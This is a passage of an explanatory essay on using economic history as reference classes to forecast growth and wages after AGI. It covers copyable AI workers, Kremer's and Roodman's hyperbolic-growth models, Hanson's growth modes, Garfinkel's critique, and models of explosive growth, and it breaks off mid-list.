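# Reference Classes from Economic History for Forecasting a Post-AGI Economy

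## What is a reference class, and what are copyable workers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. No economy has ever had it, so economists, historians and AI researchers often begin their forecasts of growth and wages with a past economy they think resembles the future one. Some choose Britain in the Industrial Revolution or the farming societies before it. Others choose the spread of electricity and the computer, or the slave plantations of the Americas. Forecasters call such a set of similar past cases a reference class. Depending on which reference class they choose, they can predict anything from a modest rise in growth with higher wages to an economy that doubles every few years while most people earn little from their work.

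AI workers differ from the workers in all of those cases because their owners can copy them like files. A copyable worker is an AI system that does a worker's job and that its owner can duplicate for the price of the hardware and energy the copy runs on. Much of the disagreement over which past economy fits best is about how much copying matters.

### Forecasting from past cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people would forecast better if they looked up how similar ventures had turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) turned the idea into a procedure for estimating the cost of roads and railways. The forecaster first chooses a reference class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. She then works out how their results were distributed.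 The simplest summary is a base rate, which is how often a given outcome occurred within the class. Last, she places the new project in that distribution, which in practice means moving her own best guess toward the class average. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7% more than planners had forecast, so a planner who estimates £1 billion for a new line would start from about £1.45 billion and change that figure only for a good reason.

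Kahneman illustrated the method with one of his own failures. His team was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the current team was slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

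Flyvbjerg calls the expert's first guess the inside view and his second the outside view. The inside view is a forecast from a causal model. The forecaster lists the parts of the problem, assumes how they affect one another, and works out what will happen. Economists do this with equations. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, and deduces that output will then grow at the same rate as the supply of computing power while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Because its conclusions follow from assumptions rather than past cases, a causal model can predict outcomes that have never happened. But if the model omits a cause, the forecast can be wrong without any warning, as the curriculum team found out.

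The outside view has the opposite fault. Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek criticize economists' usual projections for excluding in advance any possibility that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, or the evolution of the human species, more than it resembles broadband. Their criticism applies to classes made up of recent technologies. A forecaster who includes the Industrial Revolution avoids this problem but has much sparser data.

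The shortage of data is a serious difficulty here. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of the method and found broadly favourable results, with some caveats. One study found that the method beat its rivals only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. In another, a simulation, a forecast that started from the reference class and was then updated on a model had a smaller error than either the class or the model alone, which is some reason to use both. But these studies mostly concern projects such as dams, housing and roads, where a planner may have hundreds of finished examples to learn from. A forecaster of AGI has only a handful of earlier economic transformations, and the records for the oldest are poor. She cannot build a proper distribution from them, so the class gives her something closer to an informed analogy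 than to a probability.

### The reference class problem

Plentiful data would not settle the matter either, because any event belongs to many classes at once and the base rate usually differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians.

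Narrowing the class to Canadian Scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is its only member and nobody knows whether he paid. Life insurers have the same problem. No one else matches a customer in every respect, so an insurer must include people who differ from her in some way, and the death rate depends on which differences it allows. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Roth and Tolbert) adapts a formal definition from Hájek (2007) that covers cases like these, in which an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each.

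Roth and Tolbert also show that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models of hospital readmission look equally accurate but disagree about many patients. Those patients' outcomes will prove at least one of the models wrong, and the hospital can correct it. Nobody can do this for the arrival of AGI, because it happens only once.

AGI could count as a new general-purpose technology (one that the whole economy uses, such as steam or electricity), a sudden increase in the number of workers, or an acceleration in world growth. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's advice, which he attributed to Flyvbjerg, to pick more than one class, look at the statistics of each, and think harder if they disagree. The classes do disagree for AGI, so a forecaster also needs a way to weigh them against each other.

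### Growth rates, doubling times and shares

World product is the total output of the world economy in a year. If it grows at a constant rate g, it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 2% a year that is 35 years, and at 30% it is about 2.6. A common shortcut divides 70 by the percentage, which works well at 2% and gives too short a time at 30%. Small differences in the rate compound into very large differences in output:

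| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 706 times |

Economists who write about AI call the bottom row "explosive growth", meaning world product grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate.

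Output per person grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of population. If output grows 3% a year and population grows 1%, output per person grows about 2%. If population grows as fast as output, output per person stays the same, however large the economy becomes. With copyable workers, the measure also depends on whether AI workers are counted. An economy of 10 people and 90 AI workers that produces 1,000 units has an output of 100 units per person but only 10 per worker, and a forecast of "output per head" could mean either.

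The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. Workers' total earnings are this share multiplied by total output. Suppose the share starts at one half, and output grows at 30% a year for ten years while the population stays the same. Output is then nearly 14 times as large, so workers earn the same as before if their share has fallen to about 3.6%. They earn more if the share is above that level and less if it is below it. Wages can therefore rise or fall when the labour share collapses during a boom.

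### Five tests for a copyable worker

*AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AI as a form of "synthetic labor" that works without fatigue in many places at once, and that its owner can replicate almost instantly at low extra cost. Five questions bring out how far this departs from human labour, and they apply equally well to any past economy:

1. How fast can the supply of workers grow?
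2. What does a worker cost to keep?
3. Who receives the income from the work?
4. Do more workers produce more ideas?
5. What stays scarce?

Human labour grows slowly. A person takes around two decades to raise and train, and world population at its fastest, in the 1960s, grew by a little over 2% a year, a rate at which it takes more than 30 years to double. The supply of AI workers depends on the supply of chips and on how efficiently software uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run such agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled every five and a half months. An agent is not equivalent to a human worker, however. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI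 deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "human-equivalent" workers in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

The speed of supply matters to the argument from comparative advantage, which says that a person can keep a job even beside a worker who is better at everything, because the better worker's time is limited and goes to whatever she does best. A commenter on *What about the horses*, an online essay about engines and horses, objected that this argument tends to assume a fixed number of workers. If an employer can add another AI worker whenever doing so is profitable, only the supply of hardware limits AI workers' time.

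People also need food and housing whether or not there is work for them, and the wage that just covers those needs is the subsistence wage. The equivalent for an AI worker is the cost of its hardware and energy. (Robin Hanson's "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that work for a living, are a thought experiment about an economy of such workers.) Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that pace, work that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year. An employer has little reason to pay a person much more than the price of an AI that does the same job, and in Restrepo's model wages do converge on the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. That cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what the computing power would earn in its next best use. If the computing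 power has very profitable uses elsewhere, wages need not be low. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that total wages in Restrepo's model end up at least as high as before AGI.

Human workers receive the income from their work unless they are enslaved. Income from an AI worker goes to whoever owns the system or the machines it runs on, as with other capital. Competition between owners may lower prices, though, and pass much of the gain to customers. People without such property would depend on whatever wages remain and on redistribution.

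A larger workforce may also produce more inventions, and each one helps more people because any number can use the same idea at once. A village that doubles in size needs twice as many ploughs, but they can all follow the same improved design. Copyable workers would take this much further, since a company could put millions of copies to work on research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Jones (2026) as noting that standard growth models can imply explosive growth when AI automates most tasks, including the production of ideas. But Philip Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argued that progress may depend more on how well researchers divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results than on how many of them there are. Copies that all start with the same hunch would also add little to the work of one.

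In farming societies the scarce input was land, a fixed factor, meaning that its supply cannot grow with the number of workers. Industry made land less important, and because machines multiplied faster than people, human labour became the scarce input, which supported wages. Copyable workers would end the scarcity of labour. The next shortage might be of chips or energy, or of "weak links", tasks that every product needs and that limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. If AI did 90 of every 100 hours of work on a product for free, people would still have to do the other 10, so the same workforce could make at most ten times as much. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that automation can produce explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. Restrepo assumes that AGI can eventually do all the work essential to growth, which leaves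 people with what he calls supplementary work. Whoever owns the scarce input can charge for it, so which input is scarce also affects who receives the income.

### The cases and their forecasts

Forecasters who study world output over thousands of years see growth speed up with farming and again with industry, and they expect AI to speed it up once more. The online essay *Explosive growth from substitution* uses the Industrial Revolution as a guide to how such growth might unfold when AI replaces labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, as reported in Knowable Magazine, conclude from the early decades of the Industrial Revolution that workers will share widely in the gains only if governments act deliberately. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) concludes from the history of steam, electricity and the computer that AI's full economic effect will take time to arrive.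 Those who start from the economies that Thomas Malthus described, where population grew until most people had just enough to live on, forecast that AI workers will multiply until wages fall to subsistence. Writers who compare AI workers to the enslaved workers of the plantations expect the income to go to the owners, as it did then. The bleakest forecast compares human workers to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief warned that human workers could become obsolete as horses did, and *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960.

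## Does past growth point to another acceleration?

Growth sped up with industry, and probably with farming before it, but researchers disagree about how this happened. Some think growth accelerates continuously, because a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. They see farming and industry as bumps on a single rising curve, which implies extremely fast growth this century if it continues. Others think the economy has moved through a few separate growth modes, long periods of roughly constant growth that each ended when a faster one began. A forecaster who accepts this second view can still expect a new mode, but has much less evidence about when it would start and how fast growth would be.

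### Continuous acceleration

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) set out the standard model of continuously accelerating growth. Kremer assumed that a larger population produces more inventions for everyone to share, and that for most of history, as Malthus argued, technology limited population size. Better technology therefore led to more people, who produced more inventions. Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

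Kremer tested this in two ways. Using estimates of world population going back a million years, he checked whether growth in each period depended on the population at its start. An exponent of 1 would mean that growth is exactly proportional to population, and his estimate for the years up to 1960 was 1.22. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had better technology and denser populations. This comparison is a useful check because it doesn't depend on guesses about the ancient world's total population. However, it supports the link between people and ideas more than it supports any particular growth curve.

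The same idea applies to output. Let Y be world product and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a is a constant and b measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Any b above 0 produces hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

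To find that date, put all the Y terms on one side, which gives Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt. Integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives

Y^−b = Y₀^−b − abt

As output rises, the left side shrinks towards zero. It reaches zero, which means infinite output, when t = 1/(abY₀^b). But aY₀^b is today's growth rate, so

time left = 1 / (b × today's growth rate)

If the economy grows at 3% a year and b is 0.5, the time left is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Output first doubles after about 20 years, then after another 14, then after another 10. Most of the change comes near the end:

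| Years from now | Growth rate per year | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 3.3 times |
| 50 | 12% | 16 times |
| 60 | 30% | 100 times |
| 67 | infinite | infinite |

No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before that date. (In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and got a "doomsday" in November 2026.) But growth in the example passes 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, seven years before the economy would become infinite. Even if the equation failed in the last few of those years, the economy would already have been transformed.

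### Roodman's model

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so it can't show how far history might have strayed from the trend. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added a random shock at every instant, using mathematics that financial economists developed to price stock options. In his model, the growth rate is aY^b, plus a constant for the wearing out of machines and knowledge, plus the shock. Shocks have lasting effects, because an epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, Roodman plotted 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

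Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, half of the futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of that median date. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not certain, but the chance that output never explodes came out at about 1 in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is right and will stay right, which is the point in doubt.

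Roodman's date depends on the data he uses. Scaling the older figures down by their margins of error gives 2050, and scaling them up gives 2043. Adding guesses that go back to one million BCE gives 2041, or 2060 if he also uses yearly figures after 1950. In another test, he used only data up to 2000 and replaced his output figures with those of the economist Brad DeLong, which moved the median from 2031 to 2022.

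World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, with b at 0.55, the simple formula gives a date about 49 years later, in 2068. Roodman's date of 2047 is two decades earlier because his fitted curve implies that an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should have been growing at roughly 6.5%. His forecast therefore assumes that growth will soon return to the trend.

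Roodman also thinks that such an economy can collapse. He built a second model, without randomness, with four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. Each input wears out and receives part of the economy's output as investment. If investment outpaces wear, all four grow faster and faster, and otherwise they usually dwindle. Steady growth almost never occurs unless the modeller assumes it. In one pair of simulations, the economy that started with 0.3% more technology, capital and skills took off around 1800, and the other stayed poor forever. He then added natural resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. The take-off came about 1,000 years earlier, but it exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero. People in this model never change how they invest, even as the resources run out, so Roodman doesn't offer it as a realistic forecast. He infers that the world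 economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that the infinite output in his main model may be a sign of a coming boom or collapse.

### Separate growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who imagined the em economy, fitted the same kind of record with a sequence of exponential curves. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000, he starts from DeLong's estimates of world product and finds three modes:

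| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of output | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 580 times so far |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. In Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector within the old economy. Hardly anyone notices it until it is large enough to raise the whole economy's growth. The change to farming was fairly abrupt, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over more gradually, because it also helped farmers produce more.

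Hanson then estimates that if the next jump were as large as the earlier ones, the doubling time would fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the later version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within the next century. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he has also described the change as a move, within five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

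This forecast depends on choosing between two models that fit about equally well. Hanson's three modes had an average error of 1.7%, while a simple sum of four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, had an average error of 1.8%. He prefers three modes because he could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. When he applied the forecast's reasoning to the four curves, the next doubling time came out at about 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years, depending on which past jump he copied. The online magazine Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) starts from the same three eras but expects only "sustained double-digit growth", with the economy doubling over a period of years.

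Hanson's curves fit far better than the best hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But they also have more adjustable parameters, which nearly always improves the fit. A fairer test is to fit the models only to data up to 1900 and compare their predictions with what happened next. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted 22-fold, because it put the changeover to industry in 2060. Hanson concludes that the method is better at estimating speeds than dates. The four-curve model's result is impressive, but the forecast of doubling within weeks comes from the three-mode model, which did worse.

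Hanson has also checked his account against archaeology. If foraging was one long mode that gave way smoothly to farming, human behaviour should not have changed suddenly 50,000 years ago, as many scholars once believed it did. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds suggest gradual change, but they would fit continuous acceleration just as well.

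### Where the ancient figures come from

Both readings depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Most estimates of ancient population come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on scattered evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed. They half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Other published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that scholars have copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. One widely used set of error margins is 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

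The figures before 10,000 BCE are less reliable. Kremer and Roodman use three guesses that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates, including one of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman calculated that the land area and population density stated for that estimate give 9.65 million people.

Estimates of output require further assumptions. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so researchers multiply population by an income per person that hardly changes. A test on world product before 1500 is therefore mostly a test on population. Roodman uses $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE, at 1990 prices, and Angus Maddison's estimates of income for the year 1, the year 1000 and from 1500 onwards. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in his series drops slightly between 1300 and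 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. DeLong instead inferred ancient incomes from how fast population was growing, and got a rise between the years 1 and 1000, where Maddison found a fall. DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for better and more varied goods, which makes the industrial mode in Hanson's fit look faster.

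The population figures themselves show where the evidence is strong. The table uses Kremer's numbers, as DeLong gives them in a paper hosted by the research organisation Equitable Growth, and converts the growth in each period into a doubling time:

| Period | World population | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 million | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 million | 570 years |
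| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 million | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 million | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 140 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 to 1.8 billion | 85 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 to 2.5 billion | 105 years |
| 1950–2000 | 2.5 to 6 billion | 40 years |

The doubling time falls, rises and falls again before 1500, then falls in almost every later row. The case for early acceleration depends largely on the population estimate for the year 1. By that estimate, population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that pace it would have grown about 450-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, but the recorded growth is only about 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, which is 1.5 times the estimate and well within the 75% margin, population grew only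 1.7-fold by 1500. That pace would have produced 30-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, less than the 64-fold growth implied by the higher figure, so growth would have slowed down instead. Roodman's checks don't rule this out, because he raised or lowered all the old figures together.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) makes the fullest case against continuous acceleration. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century, and found very little support for it. He mainly objected to the data, tracing Kremer's population estimates between 10,000 and 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined newer archaeological evidence, including studies that use radiocarbon dates to track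 regional populations. The best-supported of these datasets conflicted at least weakly with a steady acceleration, and the radiocarbon studies often showed isolated bursts of growth.

Garfinkel also questioned Kremer's explanation. Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. Garfinkel also thinks the model overstates the role of innovation, since much growth in farming societies came from clearing land and from the spread of crops and animals. He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend that had been running for millennia. In the discussion that followed, he reported fitting the equation to population figures only up to 1700. His estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value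 for exponential growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, and he doubted the radiocarbon data. He argued that without those figures, people have to rely on their prior expectations. He finds a growth rate that rises continuously but randomly more natural than two sudden jumps, because three separate modes need more adjustable parameters and fit the period after 1500 badly. He also suspects that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because history is usually told that way.

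Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy needn't look like two exponential curves added together. The growth after 1500 also had an unusual cause, since potatoes and maize from the Americas let Europe and Asia feed many more people. And he finds it plausible that foraging, farming and industrial societies each have their own ceiling on growth, because they differ so much. For example, nomadic foragers couldn't accumulate much capital, and farming societies had only plants, animals, wind and water for energy.

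Roodman objected that Garfinkel was testing the wrong number. A growth rate proportional to the economy's size means that b is 1, but an economy with any b above 0 still accelerates to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He also pointed out that researchers can't tell which curve fits better until they state how random errors behave, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate, including Hanson's work. It doesn't make the ancient data more reliable, but Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 still includes values that would produce an explosion. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he added that this gives little support to a forecast of steady growth, because Hanson's modes also lead to an extreme forecast.

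Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, makes a similar point in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*. He thinks the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. If better data disproved continuous acceleration, he would turn to Hanson's forecast, which also has growth taking off within about a century. He concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker if it relied on growth modes.

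Garfinkel's objections are strongest for the period before 1500, and Christiano grants most of them. Both sides accept that growth clearly accelerated between about 1500 and 1950, but they disagree about whether this was the last, visible part of a long trend or a single transition. The data aren't enough to settle this, so a forecaster's choice depends heavily on which explanation they found more believable beforehand.

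### A new fit in 2025

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found elements of both readings. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially but slowly, taking about 2,800 years (2,080 in the paper's abstract) to become 2.7 times as large. Between 3000 BCE and 1700, it grew a little faster than exponentially. Yakovenko describes the growth rate in this period as a constant plus a part proportional to population, which became the larger part only around 1200. Growth then jumped to a faster curve in about 1693, and from 1700 to 2000 it was close to hyperbolic, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030.

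The jump around 1700 is hard to reconcile with a single continuous trend. If the curve that fits the years before 1700 had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of 8 billion, and the curve would reach infinity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. His data before 1800 come from a database that, according to Roodman, mostly interpolates between the same old estimates. The 1700 break is therefore better evidence than anything he finds about the first 10,000 years.

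Unlike Yakovenko's curves, Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it can show whether the break was bigger than chance would produce. When he used only data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data. Three consecutive surprises in the same direction suggest that the industrial century was more than an ordinary fluctuation around a long trend.

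### Growth since 1960

Models of continuous acceleration have fit the data poorly since about 1960. Using DeLong's data, the research group AI Impacts found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth rates over the long run rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. In *1960*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander showed that the economy's doubling time was falling in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, until the trend broke around 1960. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In Roodman's fit, output since 1960 falls increasingly far below the model's predictions.

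Supporters of continuous acceleration argue that growth stopped accelerating because richer parents started having fewer children. Higher output no longer produced more people, which broke one link in Kremer's loop. Some supporters expect AI workers to restore that link. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after the trend had failed, and it makes the forecast depend on a claim about AI that the historical record can't test.

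Steady growth looks more like a growth mode. Output per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of a hyperbola. But Hanson's preferred three-mode model also predicted acceleration. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 11.6% a year, and should have accounted for half of total growth dynamics in 2020, with slow-growing farming as the other half. That implies world growth of nearly 6% in 2020 and more each year after. Growth actually averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. Adding DeLong's allowance for better goods, about 0.7 points a year if spread evenly, doesn't close the gap. Hanson's four-curve model, whose industrial mode doubles every 15 years, comes closer to the actual figure.

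### What two transitions can establish

Hanson's record of world output contains only two changes of growth mode, the start of farming and the start of industry. By his count, output doubled about 26 times across the three modes. If a new mode is equally likely to start during any doubling, two changes in 26 doublings suggest a chance of about 8% per doubling. The chance of another change within the next four doublings, which would take about 75 years at the recent pace, would then be 27%. But because the estimate rests on only two events, the true chance over those four doublings could plausibly be anything from 4% to 68%. The calculation also assumes that the next mode would be faster and that physical limits don't prevent this.

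Even this range is too narrow, because it depends on accepting Hanson's list of modes. Adding his 58-year mode gives three changes, and treating the Industrial Revolution as part of a continuous trend gives no separate changes. His dates for the next transition also vary with how the length of a mode is measured. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as hunting or farming did, the transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Other measures give 2067, 2075 or 2120.

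In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, the economic researcher Tom Davidson suggests an "ignorance perspective" that uses the record without choosing between the two readings. Growth has sped up a great deal in the past, and nobody fully understands why, or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. On this view, a forecaster should give some probability to another acceleration, but can't estimate that probability much more precisely from the historical data alone.

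## Do growth models predict an explosion?

The historical record can't show why growth would speed up again, so forecasters also use growth models, which are equations that link an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. In most of these models, growth becomes explosive once AI can replace people in all the work that output depends on. In some, growth is much slower, at times barely faster than today's, as long as people still have to do a small part of that work.

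### The ideas feedback

Output depends on labour, capital and technology. Capital means machines, buildings and equipment, and technology means the ideas that let people produce more from the same inputs. Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can use output to get more of it. Capital is accumulable because a farmer can trade part of a harvest for a plough. Technology is too, because a society with spare food can support people who experiment.

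Before the late 19th century, labour could also accumulate, since extra food kept more children alive. Tom Davidson's 2021 report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), extends Michael Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas to output as a whole.

Capital alone can't make growth accelerate. If a workshop has ten workers, an eleventh lathe adds little and a fiftieth stands idle. A workshop with 50 workers and 50 lathes makes about five times as much as one with ten of each, and a better lathe design helps all 50 workers. Doubling both labour and capital therefore doubles output, and the extra ideas people find in a larger economy raise it further. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

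The loop ended around 1880, when richer parents began having fewer children and higher output no longer produced more workers. Capital and technology alone didn't have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating, and income per person in the richest countries settled at about 2% growth a year. Over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income growth has stayed flat, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Slower population growth will probably also slow growth in the number of researchers, so Davidson thought stagnation was plausible too.

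Copyable AI workers would restore the link between output and the number of workers. Output would pay for more chips to run more AI workers, some of whom would do research that raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that models of this type also explain why long-run growth has never been much faster than about 3% a year, roughly the fastest that human populations grow. They concede that other economists give more weight to institutions, such as property rights and political systems. If those economists are right, adding workers may raise growth less than these models predict.

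### The condition for an explosion

The loop accelerates only if it is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A = a constant × I^λ ÷ A^φ

Y is output, A is technology, and K is everything the economy can accumulate, including AI workers. A 1% increase in K raises output by β%. I is research spending, λ measures how well research responds to extra spending, and φ measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

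Suppose that output, capital and research spending all grow at the same steady rate g. Technology can keep growing steadily only if the growth in research spending exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that technology grows at (λ/φ) × g. Output then grows at the rate of technology plus β times the rate of capital:

growth of output = (λ/φ + β) × g

This equals g only if λ/φ + β is exactly 1. If the sum is more than 1, a 1% rise in output eventually adds enough inputs to raise output by more than 1%, and growth accelerates. If the sum is less than 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, keeps it going.

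Erdil and Besiroglu use a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States. When people do the work, capital's exponent β is about 0.3, so the sum is about 0.62 and the loop fades. If AI workers can replace people, K also includes labour and β rises to about 1, because a second copy of every factory and its AI workers should produce as much as the first. The sum is then about 1.32, and growth explodes.

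The sum still reaches 1 even if β falls to 0.68, so inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land, could account for up to about a third of production without preventing an explosion. But this result depends heavily on the equations' assumption that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

### Forecasts for an economy without human workers

Robin Hanson built an early model of this kind in 2001. In Erdil and Besiroglu's account, AI in the model is at first so expensive that firms use it only where it has the greatest advantage over people. As its price falls, it takes over most jobs. With cautious assumptions, output grows at 4.3% a year before the change and at about 40% a year afterwards, which cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 2. Hanson assumed that computing capacity would improve at roughly the same 40% rate, so slower progress in hardware would mean slower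 growth.

Davidson's report, written before ChatGPT, looked at a wide range of models designed to explain steady modern growth. Most of them produced explosive growth once he assumed that capital could replace labour very effectively. He compared this with a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because respondents saw growth data only for the 20th century, weren't asked about extreme outcomes, and rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

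Erdil and Besiroglu themselves think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even. Their estimate is more bullish than it looks beside Davidson's, because it includes the chance that such AI never arrives. They examined nine objections and concluded that none of them rules out explosive growth:

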